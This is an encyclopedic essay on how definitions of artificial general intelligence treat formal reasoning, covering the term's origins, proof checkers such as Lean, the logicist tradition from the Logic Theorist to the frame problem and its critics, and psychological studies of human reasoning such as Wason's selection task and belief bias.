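# Human-level general intelligence and formal reasoning in definitions of AI

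## What human-level, general and formal reasoning mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with broad ability at about human level or above. Authors disagree about how broad the ability must be, what level it must reach, and how much weight to give formal reasoning. Formal reasoning means drawing conclusions by explicit rules that preserve truth, so that anyone can check each step without knowing what the sentences are about. Logic and mathematical proof are the standard examples. Some authors treat formal reasoning as the core of intelligence, some list it as one ability among ten, and some ignore abilities and ask only which tasks a machine can do.

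The choice of definition now matters in practice. When OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. By some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, as the journalist Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says such claims are hard to verify because people mean different things by "human-level intelligence" and no test is universally accepted.

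### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about weapons that Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote for a nanotechnology conference in 1997. He meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could reason with general knowledge and serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. The machines did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in these kinds of work.

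The term spread from a separate source. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI" and asked friends for a less controversial title. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. The book described systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied complex problems, and can learn to solve new ones that they did not know about when they were created.

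Neither definition mentions logic, proof or mathematics. The link between intelligence and proof predates the term and goes back at least to the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems of logic.

### Deduction, proof and proof checkers

In a deduction, the reasoner intends the premises to guarantee the conclusion. A short example, slightly reworded, comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*:

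> Every tiger is a mammal.
> No mammal has scales.
> Therefore, no tiger has scales.

An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The tiger argument is valid because every argument of the form "all A are B, no B are C, therefore no A are C" is valid. "All spider monkeys are elephants, no elephants are animals ..." is also valid, even though both premises and the conclusion are false.

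The encyclopedia also wrongly presents the tiger argument as sound. Pangolins are mammals and have scales, so one of its premises is false. The argument is still valid, and its conclusion is true. Anyone who can follow the pattern can confirm that it is valid, but checking whether it is sound requires some knowledge of zoology.

The logical form of an ordinary sentence is often unclear, so logicians write in artificial languages that make it explicit. A formal proof is a sequence of statements in such a language, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by stated rules. Proofs in mathematics journals are rarely formal in this sense, because mathematicians skip routine steps that they expect trained readers to fill in.

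A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from a stated rule. The checker could contain errors, so its designers keep the kernel, the part that applies the rules, as small as possible. The kernel of one checker, HOL Light, has fewer than 500 lines of code, few enough for people to inspect by hand, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*. Another checker, Lean, began in 2013 as Leonardo de Moura's project at Microsoft for proving computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). De Moura describes a small gap that Lean found in a mathematician's argument. Lean rejected a step that needed n − 3 to be greater than zero because the argument had established only that n was greater than 2, which allows n = 3, and the mathematician added a footnote to the published paper.

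Until recently, writing formal proofs took so much work that most mathematicians avoided it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalizing OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow would take 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. Cook's estimate uses a rule of thumb of forty hours per textbook page and assumes that a research page takes twenty times as long. The factor of twenty is a guess, but without it the estimate would still be 6,640 hours.

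### Choosing the premises

Suppose a traveller has to be in another city by noon tomorrow and the railway workers have called a strike. She can easily make the deduction: if no trains run, she cannot go by rail; no trains will run; so she cannot go by rail. It is harder to know whether the second premise is true, since many strikes leave a reduced service, and which other facts matter. The coaches may sell out tonight, the roads will be worse than usual, a friend may be driving that way, and the meeting might be able to start at two. The rules of logic don't determine which of these facts she should look for or when she should stop looking.

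New information can also make her plan pointless, even if the plan was good, as when she gets a message at six in the morning saying that the union has called off the strike. A valid deductive argument, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises are added to it.

Burnell and colleagues break problem solving into steps that fit this case well: represent the problem, find the relevant knowledge, divide the problem into sub-goals, plan the actions, and carry them out. They mention reasoning only at the last step, which probably understates its role in the earlier ones, but much of that earlier reasoning is of other kinds. If the traveller expects half the trains to run because half ran last time, she is reasoning by induction. In induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, true premises make the conclusion very likely but don't guarantee it. If she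 sees an empty platform and infers that the strike has started early, she is reasoning to the best explanation, which philosophers call abduction. She also reasons causally about how a rail strike affects the motorway, and practically about what to do given what she wants. Probability theory can formalize some of this reasoning, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

Mathematics is not the same as formal reasoning either. In their taxonomy, Burnell and colleagues use "mathematical reasoning" to mean calculation, including basic arithmetic and algebra, and classify mathematical problem solving separately. Research mathematics involves more than both. The essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the aim of mathematics as discovering significant truths and understanding their connections, with proof used to validate the discoveries. Mathematicians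 have to decide which questions are worth asking and which concepts to define before they have anything to prove.

For a long time the distinction hardly mattered, because progress on one goal of mathematics usually brought progress on the others. Mathematicians could therefore use one or two goals as proxies for the rest. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), AI tools are particularly likely to disrupt this arrangement. AI may also become able to choose questions and concepts. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July of that year that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at making new conjectures and insightful definitions. But these achievements are separate from proof, and evidence that AI can do one is not automatically evidence that it can do the other.

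### Level and generality

Generality is the breadth of what a system can do or learn, and level is how well it does it. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, in Musser's comparison, were barely articulate but general, since a user could ask them for almost anything that can be put into words.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Position*, used these two dimensions to classify existing systems. They rated the chess program Stockfish as narrow and superhuman, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but at the lowest level of AI. They did not count calculators as AI. Also in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGI, because generality is the property that matters. Morris and colleagues agreed with them about what the models could do,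 but replied that breadth without reliability is not enough, so a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong has not reached the required level.

Generality is also a matter of degree. Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence, including human intelligence, will ever be totally general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses this to object to the whole idea of "human-level" intelligence. It argues that human competence fits a narrow range of ecological and cultural circumstances, and that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. The objection about the reference point is fair, but an author can meet it by naming a comparison group. Human narrowness is a problem only for definitions of AGI that require unlimited problem-solving, and few do.

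Definitions of human-level AI compare machines with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which divides general intelligence into ten domains, uses a well-educated adult as its standard. In surveys about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI experts estimate when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The choice of group makes a large difference for formal reasoning, because people vary widely in their skill at proof.

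| Source | Comparison group | Consequence for skill at proof |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | Few in the sample write proofs, so modest skill earns a high rank |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | The bar depends on what the adult studied |
| Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the skill in question | Only people trained in proof count, so the same skill ranks much lower |
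| HLMI surveys | Human workers, at every task | The bar includes professional mathematicians |

### Process, capacity and performance

A definition of AI can describe what goes on inside a machine (process), its mental abilities (capacity) or the work it can do (performance). Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes five targets (structure, behaviour, capability, function and principle) and argues that each needs its own measure, but the three broader categories are enough for most disputes about formal reasoning.

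The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, which is a claim about its inner processes. Most recent authors avoid definitions of this sort. Morris and colleagues call them impractical because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. Burnell and colleagues likewise define abilities by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. A system's success under such a definition therefore shows little about its mechanisms. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), most current AI systems function like natural minds in their outputs, but their internal mechanisms differ from those of humans.

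The distinction between capacity and performance is subtler. Linguists and psychologists draw a related distinction between competence, what someone can do under favourable conditions, and performance, what they do when other factors interfere. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of someone who still has the capacity to read when their view is blocked. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes up the psychologist Chaz Firestone's argument that, in tests of AI, a score may misrepresent the underlying competence because of how testers present a task to people and to machines. A model can also score well on a test of an ability it lacks if the answers were in its training data.

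If a machine produces a formal proof and Lean accepts it, this establishes performance, because the machine has proved the theorem. Establishing a general capacity for deduction requires testing the machine on many problems of different kinds, including ones it has never seen. The proof also doesn't reveal the process that produced it, since Lean would accept the same file whether the machine derived it line by line, found it after a million failed attempts, or copied it.

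### Operationalisation

Operationalising a vague notion means replacing it with observable conditions. Alan Turing did this in 1950 when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. *A Definition of AGI* does the same for general intelligence, using batteries of tests that psychologists give to people.

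A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that different choices can give different verdicts on the same system. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using several families of definition. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on psychological test profile or efficiency of learning. Under an economic definition, there was too little evidence about labour to decide. These verdicts are one author's judgement of evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they may be out of date.

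A forecast with a date needs precise definitions more than a philosophical argument does. "AGI by 2035" can't be judged right or wrong until someone has written down what forecasters call resolution criteria, the observations that would count as AGI. The wording can change the predicted date considerably. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labor, two milestones that a casual reader might take for the same thing.

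A test used as a stand-in for general intelligence usually leaves something out. Morris and colleagues observe that modern language models pass some versions of Turing's test, and that in practice the test has often shown how easy people are to fool. Using proof as a stand-in carries a similar risk. Wang argues that skill at solving problems is a rough guide to the ability to learn among humans, because people start from similar innate capabilities, but that a computer system can score highly on a test without being able to learn at all. A person who proves a hard theorem can almost certainly also replan a journey around a strike, but a machine that proves one has to be tested separately on replanning.

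Whether formal reasoning is necessary for human-level general intelligence is therefore a separate question from whether it is sufficient. Most adults manage their lives without ever writing a formal proof, which is a reason to doubt that it is necessary. If it is sufficient, a machine that could prove whatever the best mathematicians can prove would qualify by that ability alone.

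## Intelligence defined as formal reasoning

Several founders of AI research held that general intelligence is essentially the manipulation of symbols by rules. The strictest version of this view is called logicism. A logicist machine stores knowledge as sentences in a formal language and selects actions by deduction, so planning a journey is the same kind of process as proving a theorem.

Logicism is right only if four things are true. Sentences in a formal language must be able to express what an intelligent agent knows about the world. Deduction from those sentences must give the conclusions the agent needs. A machine must be able to find the useful deductions among an enormous number of useless ones. And abilities that don't work this way, such as seeing and moving, must be peripheral to intelligence.

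### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, Newell and Simon first described the program in a June 1956 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

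The program worked backward from the theorem it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that a substitution would turn into the goal. For example, one early theorem in *Principia* is "if p implies not-p, then not-p". One of the axioms is "if A or A, then A". Replacing A with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" means the same as "p implies not-p", and the proof is complete.

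When no substitution worked, the program replaced the goal with a new one. To prove B, it searched its list for a theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it looked for a theorem "A implies B" and then tried to prove "B implies C". Each new goal could lead to others, and the search succeeded when one of them matched something already on the list.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the one in the book. History of Information overstates the program's ability when it says the program proved theorems as well as a talented mathematician. All 52 theorems belong to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", where a simple mechanical procedure, the truth table, can determine whether any formula is always true. By 1960 a more systematic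 program had proved all 52.

The method of search mattered more than the theorems, and Newell and Simon (1975) generalised it into an account of problem solving in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. On this account, stating a problem means specifying a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces candidates. In chess, checkmate is easy to recognise, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so a player generates plausible moves and judges each one by rough and often mistaken measures. A system with limited time is intelligent to the extent that it tries good candidates early.

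In theorem proving, the rules of logic determine which steps are allowed but not which one to try next. So even in AI's first big success at formal reasoning, Newell and Simon identified intelligence with good guessing about which step to try.

### The advice taker

John McCarthy wanted to extend deduction from mathematics to everyday life. At a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, he proposed the advice taker, a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do. A person could improve the program by adding facts, without rewriting any code.

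In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The premises include the facts that the desk and car are at home and that the home and airport are in the same county. They also include the general rules that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and that anything at the desk is also wherever the desk is. From these premises, the program would deduce that the person should walk to the car. McCarthy had not yet programmed any of this.

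The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the example in the discussion after the talk. Calling a taxi might be cheaper than driving, he said, and the traveller might do better to cancel the flight. The premises also left out time, although the right choice depends on when the plane leaves and how fast the car is. Adding all this would make the deduction far more complex. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to pick out the few that should serve as premises, and he doubted that any program could separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones whatever the problem.

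McCarthy replied that the logic was meant to be faultless even though nobody could guarantee the premises. He accepted that the example was too simple, but thought it already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once these were solved it would be easy to add complexity. He partly addressed the problem of relevance by proposing that the program file facts under the goals they served, so that wanting to be somewhere would call up facts about travel. This works when the designer knows beforehand what each fact will be useful for, but it helps much less with a strike, a cancelled meeting or a friend who happens to be driving the same way.

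### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The best-known general statement of the symbolic view comes from the lecture that Newell and Simon gave in October 1975, when they received the Turing Award, and published in March 1976. Newell and Simon worded their hypothesis as follows:

> A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

In their definition, symbols are physical patterns that can combine into larger structures called expressions. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out. General intelligent action means action with the same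 scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

The physical symbol system hypothesis combines two claims. The necessity claim is that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. The sufficiency claim is that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to produce general intelligence. Newell and Simon presented both as empirical claims that could be false.

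Neither claim equates intelligence with deduction. Newell and Simon traced their idea back to formal logic, but they described logic as a game played with meaningless tokens. They argued that symbols in their sense arrived only in 1956, with programming techniques that let one structure in memory point to another. A chess program that compares moves by rough estimates is a physical symbol system, although it does not construct proofs. Someone can therefore accept the physical symbol system hypothesis and reject logicism.

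They supported sufficiency by listing working programs that solved puzzles, scheduled tasks, played chess at the level of serious amateurs, and understood some language. These programs showed that symbol systems could do many separate things, but not that one system could do them all. A different argument makes sufficiency almost trivial. Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system* cites David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau's point that if any signal in a computer counts as a symbol, then symbol systems are universal computers. A universal computer can in principle simulate anything that a digital description can capture, presumably including a brain. But this argument doesn't show how to organise the machine, and it applies equally to a computer running a neural network.

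Newell and Simon relied on psychology to argue that intelligence requires symbols. Researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then wrote programs that went through similar steps. The General Problem Solver, a successor to the Logic Theorist, took many of its basic mechanisms from such records. This is decent evidence about how people solve puzzles, but puzzles are where explicit steps are most likely to be found, and experiments on human reasoning show many departures from logic. Newell and Simon also argued that no rival theory in psychology was specific enough to build. That argument no longer holds, because neural networks are specific enough to build, and they compute with large arrays of numbers in which no single number need stand for anything. Defenders can call those arrays symbols too, but then the claim that intelligence requires symbols excludes very little.

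### The frame problem

Logicism makes stronger commitments, and these caused difficulty even in a very simple case. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove formally that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into a conversation. The proof failed until they added the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the difficulty with an object, A, that is red and in the house. There are two rules:

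1. After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
2. After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose someone paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the rules, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

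The obvious fix is to add two more rules, known as frame axioms: moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting it doesn't change its position. The right conclusion then follows. But most actions leave most things unchanged, so a world with M kinds of action and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 statements about what doesn't change. Some of them will also be false in odd cases, such as when moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour.

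A designer would rather write one general rule, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. If "A is blue" follows from the machine's current premises, it will still follow after someone adds the premise that A has been painted another color.

### Non-monotonic logic

Logicists replied by developing non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes that a rule has only the exceptions the known facts require. The machine concludes that A is still blue, and withdraws the conclusion if it learns that A has been painted.

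Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested these logics on a short story now called the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a man. By default, loaded guns stay loaded and living people stay alive. The intended conclusion is that the man dies, but the axioms also allow the gun to become unloaded during the wait, in which case he survives. Each outcome breaks one default, so the logics gave no reason to prefer the intended one and supported only the weaker conclusion that one or the other had happened. Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in every logic they used.

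The logicists had an answer within months. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), an unsigned document kept among McCarthy's computer files, reports two new formalisms that solve the problem by giving earlier events priority. Nothing unloads the gun during the wait, so it stays loaded and the shot kills Fred. After more work of this kind, the technical frame problem is now more or less solved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

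The solution creates a difficulty for anyone who identifies intelligence with formal reasoning, because a non-monotonic conclusion can be false even when every premise is true. This would happen if A had landed in the paint and nobody had told the machine. These logics keep the explicit rules, but the rules are no longer guaranteed to preserve truth. That was probably the right choice, since people also act on assumptions that might fail, but it implies that deduction alone was not enough.

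### McDermott's critique

In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), Drew McDermott rejected the idea that most thinking is deduction. His change of mind carried weight because he had helped create non-monotonic logic. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986) quotes his central complaint that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". For example, someone who finds an empty soda cup and infers how it got there is reasoning to the best explanation rather than deducing.

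The quotation comes from another unsigned document in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, which also contains a good reply. According to the reply, the question is which inferences a machine could usefully make by deduction, whether or not people make them that way. Someone who has never studied geometry may just see that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, and Euclid's geometry made that intuition provable. Similarly, checking what a computer program does became a deduction once logicians had given programming languages a precise meaning. On this view common sense is next, though each earlier extension took years of work and sometimes major inventions.

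A geometer's axioms already state which features of a triangle matter, but someone matching a model to the world has to decide what matters. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* concedes that this involves other kinds of reasoning besides deduction. In its example, someone finds the height of a building by dropping a barometer from the roof and timing its fall. The distance is s = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, so a fall of three seconds gives about 44 metres. The calculation is trivial and strict, but the person needs common sense to pick the formula, decide that air resistance doesn't matter much, and read the watch at the right moments. The paper still maintains that deduction accounts for much of the reasoning inside the model.

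Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, went further and argued that reasoning can waste an agent's time. From "it is raining" a machine can validly deduce "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", and it can keep making such deductions forever. Whether an inference is worth making depends on what the agent wants and what it expects the inference to achieve, and the axioms contain neither. Two agents with identical beliefs could therefore behave intelligently or stupidly depending on their motives. Doyle wanted to keep the logicists' practice of writing knowledge down precisely before programming, but to include goals and plans as well as facts.

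Conflicting beliefs pose a further problem. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a machine with two conflicting beliefs could deduce anything. People often hold conflicting beliefs without this happening. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, argued that mistakes of perception and learning make such conflicts unavoidable. He nevertheless credited logicians with showing how much depends on the content of a system's knowledge, and with recognizing that knowledge stored as statements can serve purposes its designer never foresaw. He complained that they neglected analogy, probability, reasoning from examples, and guesses that start out faulty and improve.

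### Dreyfus on relevance and skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a more radical criticism since the 1960s. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. If its job is to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if its job is to clean the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now exposed. The designer could write rules saying which facts matter in which context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, which would require knowing which features of the situation matter. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argued that this leads to an endless regress of contexts.

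One reply is that people also overlook things, so a machine can stop after a reasonable amount of thought. McDermott described a similar strategy, in which the robot updates only the facts that its action directly concerns. It would then miss a spoon in the cup, as a person might. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to specify what counts as a reasonable amount.

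Dreyfus also argued that expertise doesn't consist of rules. A learner driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and usually can't state a rule that covers what they do. If he is right, writing down an expert's knowledge as sentences would leave out what makes them an expert.

Dreyfus's argument about relevance is a strong objection to logicism but a much weaker one to machine intelligence in general. Large language models choose relevant facts in ordinary conversation, imperfectly but often well, and nobody wrote rules of relevance for them. They learned from examples, which is roughly how Dreyfus thought people acquire skills. He was right that hand-written rules would not capture relevance, but that doesn't show that computers can't handle it. A computer can follow exact rules of arithmetic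 while running a model that has no explicit rules about everyday objects such as cups and cupboards.

### Moravec on perception and movement

A theorem prover receives its problem in symbols, but a robot has to start from camera images. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He explained that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent. People therefore find proof harder than walking, which relies on old mechanisms that work without conscious effort.

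Logicists could answer that seeing and walking, however difficult, are not part of intelligence. Birnbaum thought that their position amounted to this, and called it politics rather than science. The answer is awkward when a definition of intelligence refers to the whole range of human action, as Newell and Simon's does. Still, Moravec's observation is about what engineers find hard, which changes as methods improve. It shows that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, but not that a mind must have a body.

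### Present-day defenders

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, still defends logic-based AI. In 2003 he and Bettina Schimanski proposed that the field should aim to build machines that do well on all established tests of intelligence and mental ability. In 2012 he and John Licato described a harder test, the Piaget-MacGyver Room. The engineers learn in advance which objects will be in the room, but not which problem their machine must solve with them. The machine counts as generally intelligent only if it can pass any test that someone could build from those objects. The proposal emphasises the last stage in Jean Piaget's theory of child development, in which adolescents learn to reason about hypotheses. Bringsjord has also argued that robots in dangerous roles should act only when they can prove that the action is permissible, because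 people can inspect a proof.

The argument about inspection is the more persuasive of the two, and it doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. The room tests much more than formal reasoning, because a machine facing an unannounced problem has to work out which objects are useful before it can deduce anything.

Other researchers combine logic with learning. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, joins a language model to a program that deduces everything it can from the premises of a geometry problem. If the deduction program can't prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the language model may suggest drawing a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner. The line splits the triangle into two smaller ones with matching sides, which lets the deduction program complete the proof. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems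 from mathematical olympiads. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind also introduced in 2024, generates candidate proofs that Lean accepts or rejects.

These systems support part of the old view. Explicit rules can settle whether a conclusion follows, and more reliably than people or language models can. But a model trained on examples suggested the useful midpoint, which no rule of deduction required. Lean also accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is important or pointless, and it can't check whether a formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. Choosing the premises and the goal takes other abilities. A machine that proves hard theorems must have some of them, at least within mathematics, where the symbols and rules are already defined.

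## How people and language models reason compared with formal logic

If people are intelligent without reasoning by formal rules, a human-level machine does not have to reason by them either. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how closely people follow logic, mostly using problems that a logician can solve in a line or two.

### Wason's four cards

The most famous of these problems is Peter Wason's selection task. It uses four cards, and every card has a letter on one face and a number on the reverse. The faces showing are:

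> A   K   4   7

Someone claims that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to pick exactly the cards one must turn over to check the claim.

In Wason's selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. When the cards include A, 4 and 7, the correct choice is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. Only five of the first 128 students chose correctly, according to Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. Of the whole group, 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone. When Wason had people turn over the 7 and they found an A, some still insisted that they hadn't needed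 to turn it.

Mathematical training improves formal reasoning less than one might expect. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians scored below 50% on an abstract version of the Wason selection task.

Changing the content of Wason's selection task can help people much more. In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) asked students to imagine a police officer enforcing the legal drinking age. Each card had a person's drink on one side and age on the other. Roughly three quarters of the students correctly chose the cards for the beer drinker and the underage person, while almost nobody solved the abstract version.

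The tasks in the two versions differ slightly, although they look the same. With letters and numbers, people have to find out whether a rule is true, while the police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for someone breaking it, which is probably easier. Familiar content doesn't make the task easy by itself. Lampinen and colleagues mention several studies in which people did badly with plausible everyday rules.

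### Belief bias

People also tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard showed this in 1983 using four kinds of syllogism (arguments with two premises and a conclusion). *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives examples and acceptance rates from the first experiment. The examples below are slightly reworded.

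| Kind | Argument | Accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
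| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

On average, participants accepted 69% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones. Believability had a larger effect, raising acceptance from 27% to 92%. Validity made no difference when participants believed the conclusion, but when the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones.

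Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that people were generally about as good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones whether or not they believed the conclusion, but belief made them readier to answer "valid". Many psychologists had concluded that people reason better about conclusions they doubt. The averages may also hide individual differences, since *When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that some participants may answer by logic and others by belief, partly depending on their cognitive capacity.

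### What people do instead

Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models holds that people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is true in it. For the invalid but believable argument about cigarettes, a reader might imagine some cheap cigarettes that aren't addictive and an expensive drug that is. The conclusion is true in that situation, and a reader who already believed it will probably stop there. To see that the argument is invalid, they have to imagine a second situation, in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes.

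In *The Psychology of Proof* (1994), Lance Rips defended a view closer to formal logic, that people have mental rules of deduction but not a complete set. This fits the card task fairly well, because most people turn over the A, which takes only the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", and few turn over the 7. His theory explains less easily why a story about beer helps so much.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994), Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that the usual answer to Wason's task isn't really a mistake. They treated people as gathering evidence about a rule that covers many cases. Suppose a vet wants to know whether a certain food always gives dogs a rash. One dog in ten eats the food, one in five has a rash, and the vet thinks the food is equally likely to always cause a rash or to have no effect.

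If the food always causes a rash, half the dogs with rashes will be eating it, compared with a tenth if it has no effect, so asking what a dog with a rash eats is quite informative. Among dogs without a rash, the proportion eating the food will be either zero or a tenth, so the vet will usually learn little from asking about one of them. The expected information gain is about 0.15 bits for a dog with a rash and 0.05 bits for a dog without one. The dog with a rash corresponds to the 4 card, which a person following formal logic would leave alone, and the dog without one corresponds to the 7.

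This is a good account of how to investigate the world, where most properties are rare, but it fits the original cards less well. The claim was about just four cards, and half of all digits are even. If a fifth of the letters are vowels, the same calculation makes the 7 about three times as informative as the 4. Oaksford and Chater therefore have to assume that people apply everyday habits to a task where those habits don't work.

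Keith Stanovich accepts that the common answers are mistakes but denies that they measure intelligence. He distinguishes intelligence from rational thinking, which includes noticing that an intuitive answer needs checking. He keeps the two clearly separate in his Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which Bruckmaier and colleagues describe as a compilation of several hundred items. If he is right, a highly intelligent person can still get the card problem wrong.

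None of these theories holds that people reliably apply logic in ordinary thought, and only Rips's comes close. This counts against logicism but not against the physical symbol system hypothesis.

### Logic and language in the brain

Brain scans suggest that logic and language depend on largely different networks. In *The Boundaries of Language and Thought in Deductive Inference*, Martin Monti, Lawrence Parsons and Daniel Osherson (2009) compared inferences that depend on words such as "if", "or" and "not" with inferences that depend on grammar, such as recognising that an active sentence and a passive one describe the same event. The grammatical inferences engaged the brain's classic language areas more than just reading the sentences did. The logical ones engaged other areas, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes.

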